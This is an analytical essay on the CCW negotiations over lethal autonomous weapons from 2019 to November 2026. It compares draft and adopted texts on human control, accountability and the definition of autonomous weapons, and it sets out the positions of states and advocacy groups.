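International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

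The principle rejects the idea that a machine could take over responsibility from its users. It was easy to accept because no state had to change a weapon to comply. A government could launch a munition with almost no limits and still meet the principle by naming an officer who would answer for it.

A group of government experts later tried to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers the nature of the weapon, human control and responsibility in separate parts. Part I characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set its target parameters, so the radar-hunting munition clearly fits.

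Part III bans the use of a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It also says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with international law. States should provide this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission without human intervention. It should also be possible to switch the weapon off in time "and/or" have it destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no data link could meet this condition with a timer.

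An earlier draft, from November 2024, was stricter. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it would have banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, the text treated human control as a means of complying with the law, so a state could now argue that a weapon able to comply without much human control does not need more. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the drafters also moved the phrase about human control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons.

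Under Part V, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). States must investigate possible violations, and they should provide training and interfaces that people can understand. But if the officer's decision to launch was lawful and careful, and nobody could have expected the munition to hit the bus, Part V does not make anyone liable for the strike.

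In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This is plausible for individual blame but too strong for accountability in general, since a state can be required to pay for harm its munition causes after every human has lost control of it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation at the talks argued more modestly for keeping the concept of human control because it helps determine who would be legally responsible for a violation.

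### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the negotiators had stopped the clock and finished early the next day. The report keeps the basic structure of the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report as Human Rights Watch and the delegations of Austria and France described it.

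| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant law | International law, especially the law of war | The law of war only |
| Ethics | Commanders should give ethical considerations due regard | No reference |
| Design and development | Covered, as well as use | No reference |
| Making or buying weapons that cannot comply | States shall refrain, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Paragraph deleted |
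| A weapon that changes its own mission | Human intervention needed for significant changes | Left for further work |

The talks also dropped a requirement from a later draft that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In December, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed this on 3 September because understanding is hard to ensure. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, that states would ensure only that the weapon *can* be understood. An officer might then launch a munition without understanding it.

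The wording on control changed too. Mako and Al-Thani report that in March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Human Rights Watch then urged states, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". American and Turkish diplomats described the result as "control and human judgment". Because "human" applies only to "judgment" in that phrase, a state could count a timer or a circuit that keeps the munition inside its search area as control. Italy's delegation said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which would allow for limits that they set before launch.

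### Defining a weapon by what it can do

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises an autonomous weapon by its capabilities. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch stated the group's understanding of this characterisation for the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. The characterisation therefore depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose for which its makers designed it. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

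On the chair's reading, a manufacturer cannot exempt a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself from the rules by selling it as a reconnaissance aircraft, or by adding an "approve" button that users can switch off. But we can then infer little from a weapon's classification about how people used it. Phalanx, for example, can fire by itself, so on this reading it seems to count as an autonomous weapon even in manual mode.

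The meaning of "capable" is less clear for a weapon that a software update could change. A drone might have the cameras, processor and explosives for autonomous attacks but lack the program that combines them. If the drone counts as capable because its owner could install that program in an hour, the category covers many ordinary drones. But if only installed software counts, an army could keep its drones outside the category by not installing the program until it needed to use them.

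The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Suppose the officer has found a battery of four radar trucks in a satellite image and sends a munition that can attack only those four. That weapon appears to fall outside the characterisation, even if it chooses the order in which to attack them. If she instead sets it to attack any radar in the area that matches a profile, the weapon chooses which objects to hit and falls within the characterisation. The exception resembles the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and it is sensible because a person has examined the four trucks that the munition will destroy.

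### Whether existing law is enough

All the main participants agree that humans remain responsible. They disagree about whether to turn human control into a new legal duty.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Russia's view that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. A rule on those terms would hardly restrict any state, because each could approve its own practice.

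Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, accepted the September report with several reservations. Its delegation said the report's references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control at every stage. It also did not want the report to become a step towards a binding treaty.

The United States has argued that the law of war already requires human judgement in applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. In its view, a single standard of control would suit some weapons badly and would hold back armies whose opponents ignore it. It prefers voluntary measures. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* describes one such measure, a non-binding American declaration on military AI that 54 states had endorsed. After the September report, American diplomats praised its paragraphs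 on control and judgement and called for several more years of technical work.

The United States is right that the existing rules apply and that missile defences and loitering munitions need different limits. But a treaty could also set different limits for different weapons, such as letting a gun like Phalanx fire at incoming missiles without approval while limiting how long munitions can search over land.

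Austria fears that without agreed rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. It said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the report at the last minute, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining issues.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes going beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank's status as a lawful target is much less likely to change while a munition is searching than that of a civilian bus that has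 briefly carried troops.

The December draft had a restriction of this kind, but negotiators had removed it by July. The radar-hunting munition would satisfy the restriction, at least formally, because its intended targets are military by nature, but it could still mistake a weather station for a radar.

Stop Killer Robots shares the ICRC's aim of banning weapons that target people, and would also prohibit those that humans cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch wants the same ban on targeting people but was willing to leave it for later negotiations, and considered even the weakened report a sufficient basis for starting them. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on binding rules in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

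### The decision of November 2026

The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Before the November review conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed opening negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

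The new mandate goes further than the old one. The experts may now develop an instrument, and the Turkish outlet Anews reports that they may also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to back a call to negotiate an instrument.

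Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then agree on stricter rules without Russian or American consent. But the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which might include the largest producers of these weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, has warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions.

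The choice between a binding protocol and a political declaration affects who has to answer for a strike. Suppose the instrument limits searches over land to two hours, and a munition hits a bus in its third hour of searching because its user set the timer wrongly. Under a binding protocol, the state would have breached an obligation, and the launch record could prove it without evidence of the officer's intent. Under a declaration, the victims would have to show that the attack violated the general law of war. If the munition hit the bus within the first two hours, after everyone had followed the rules, even a binding limit would not help the victims, and they would need something like Crootof's war torts.
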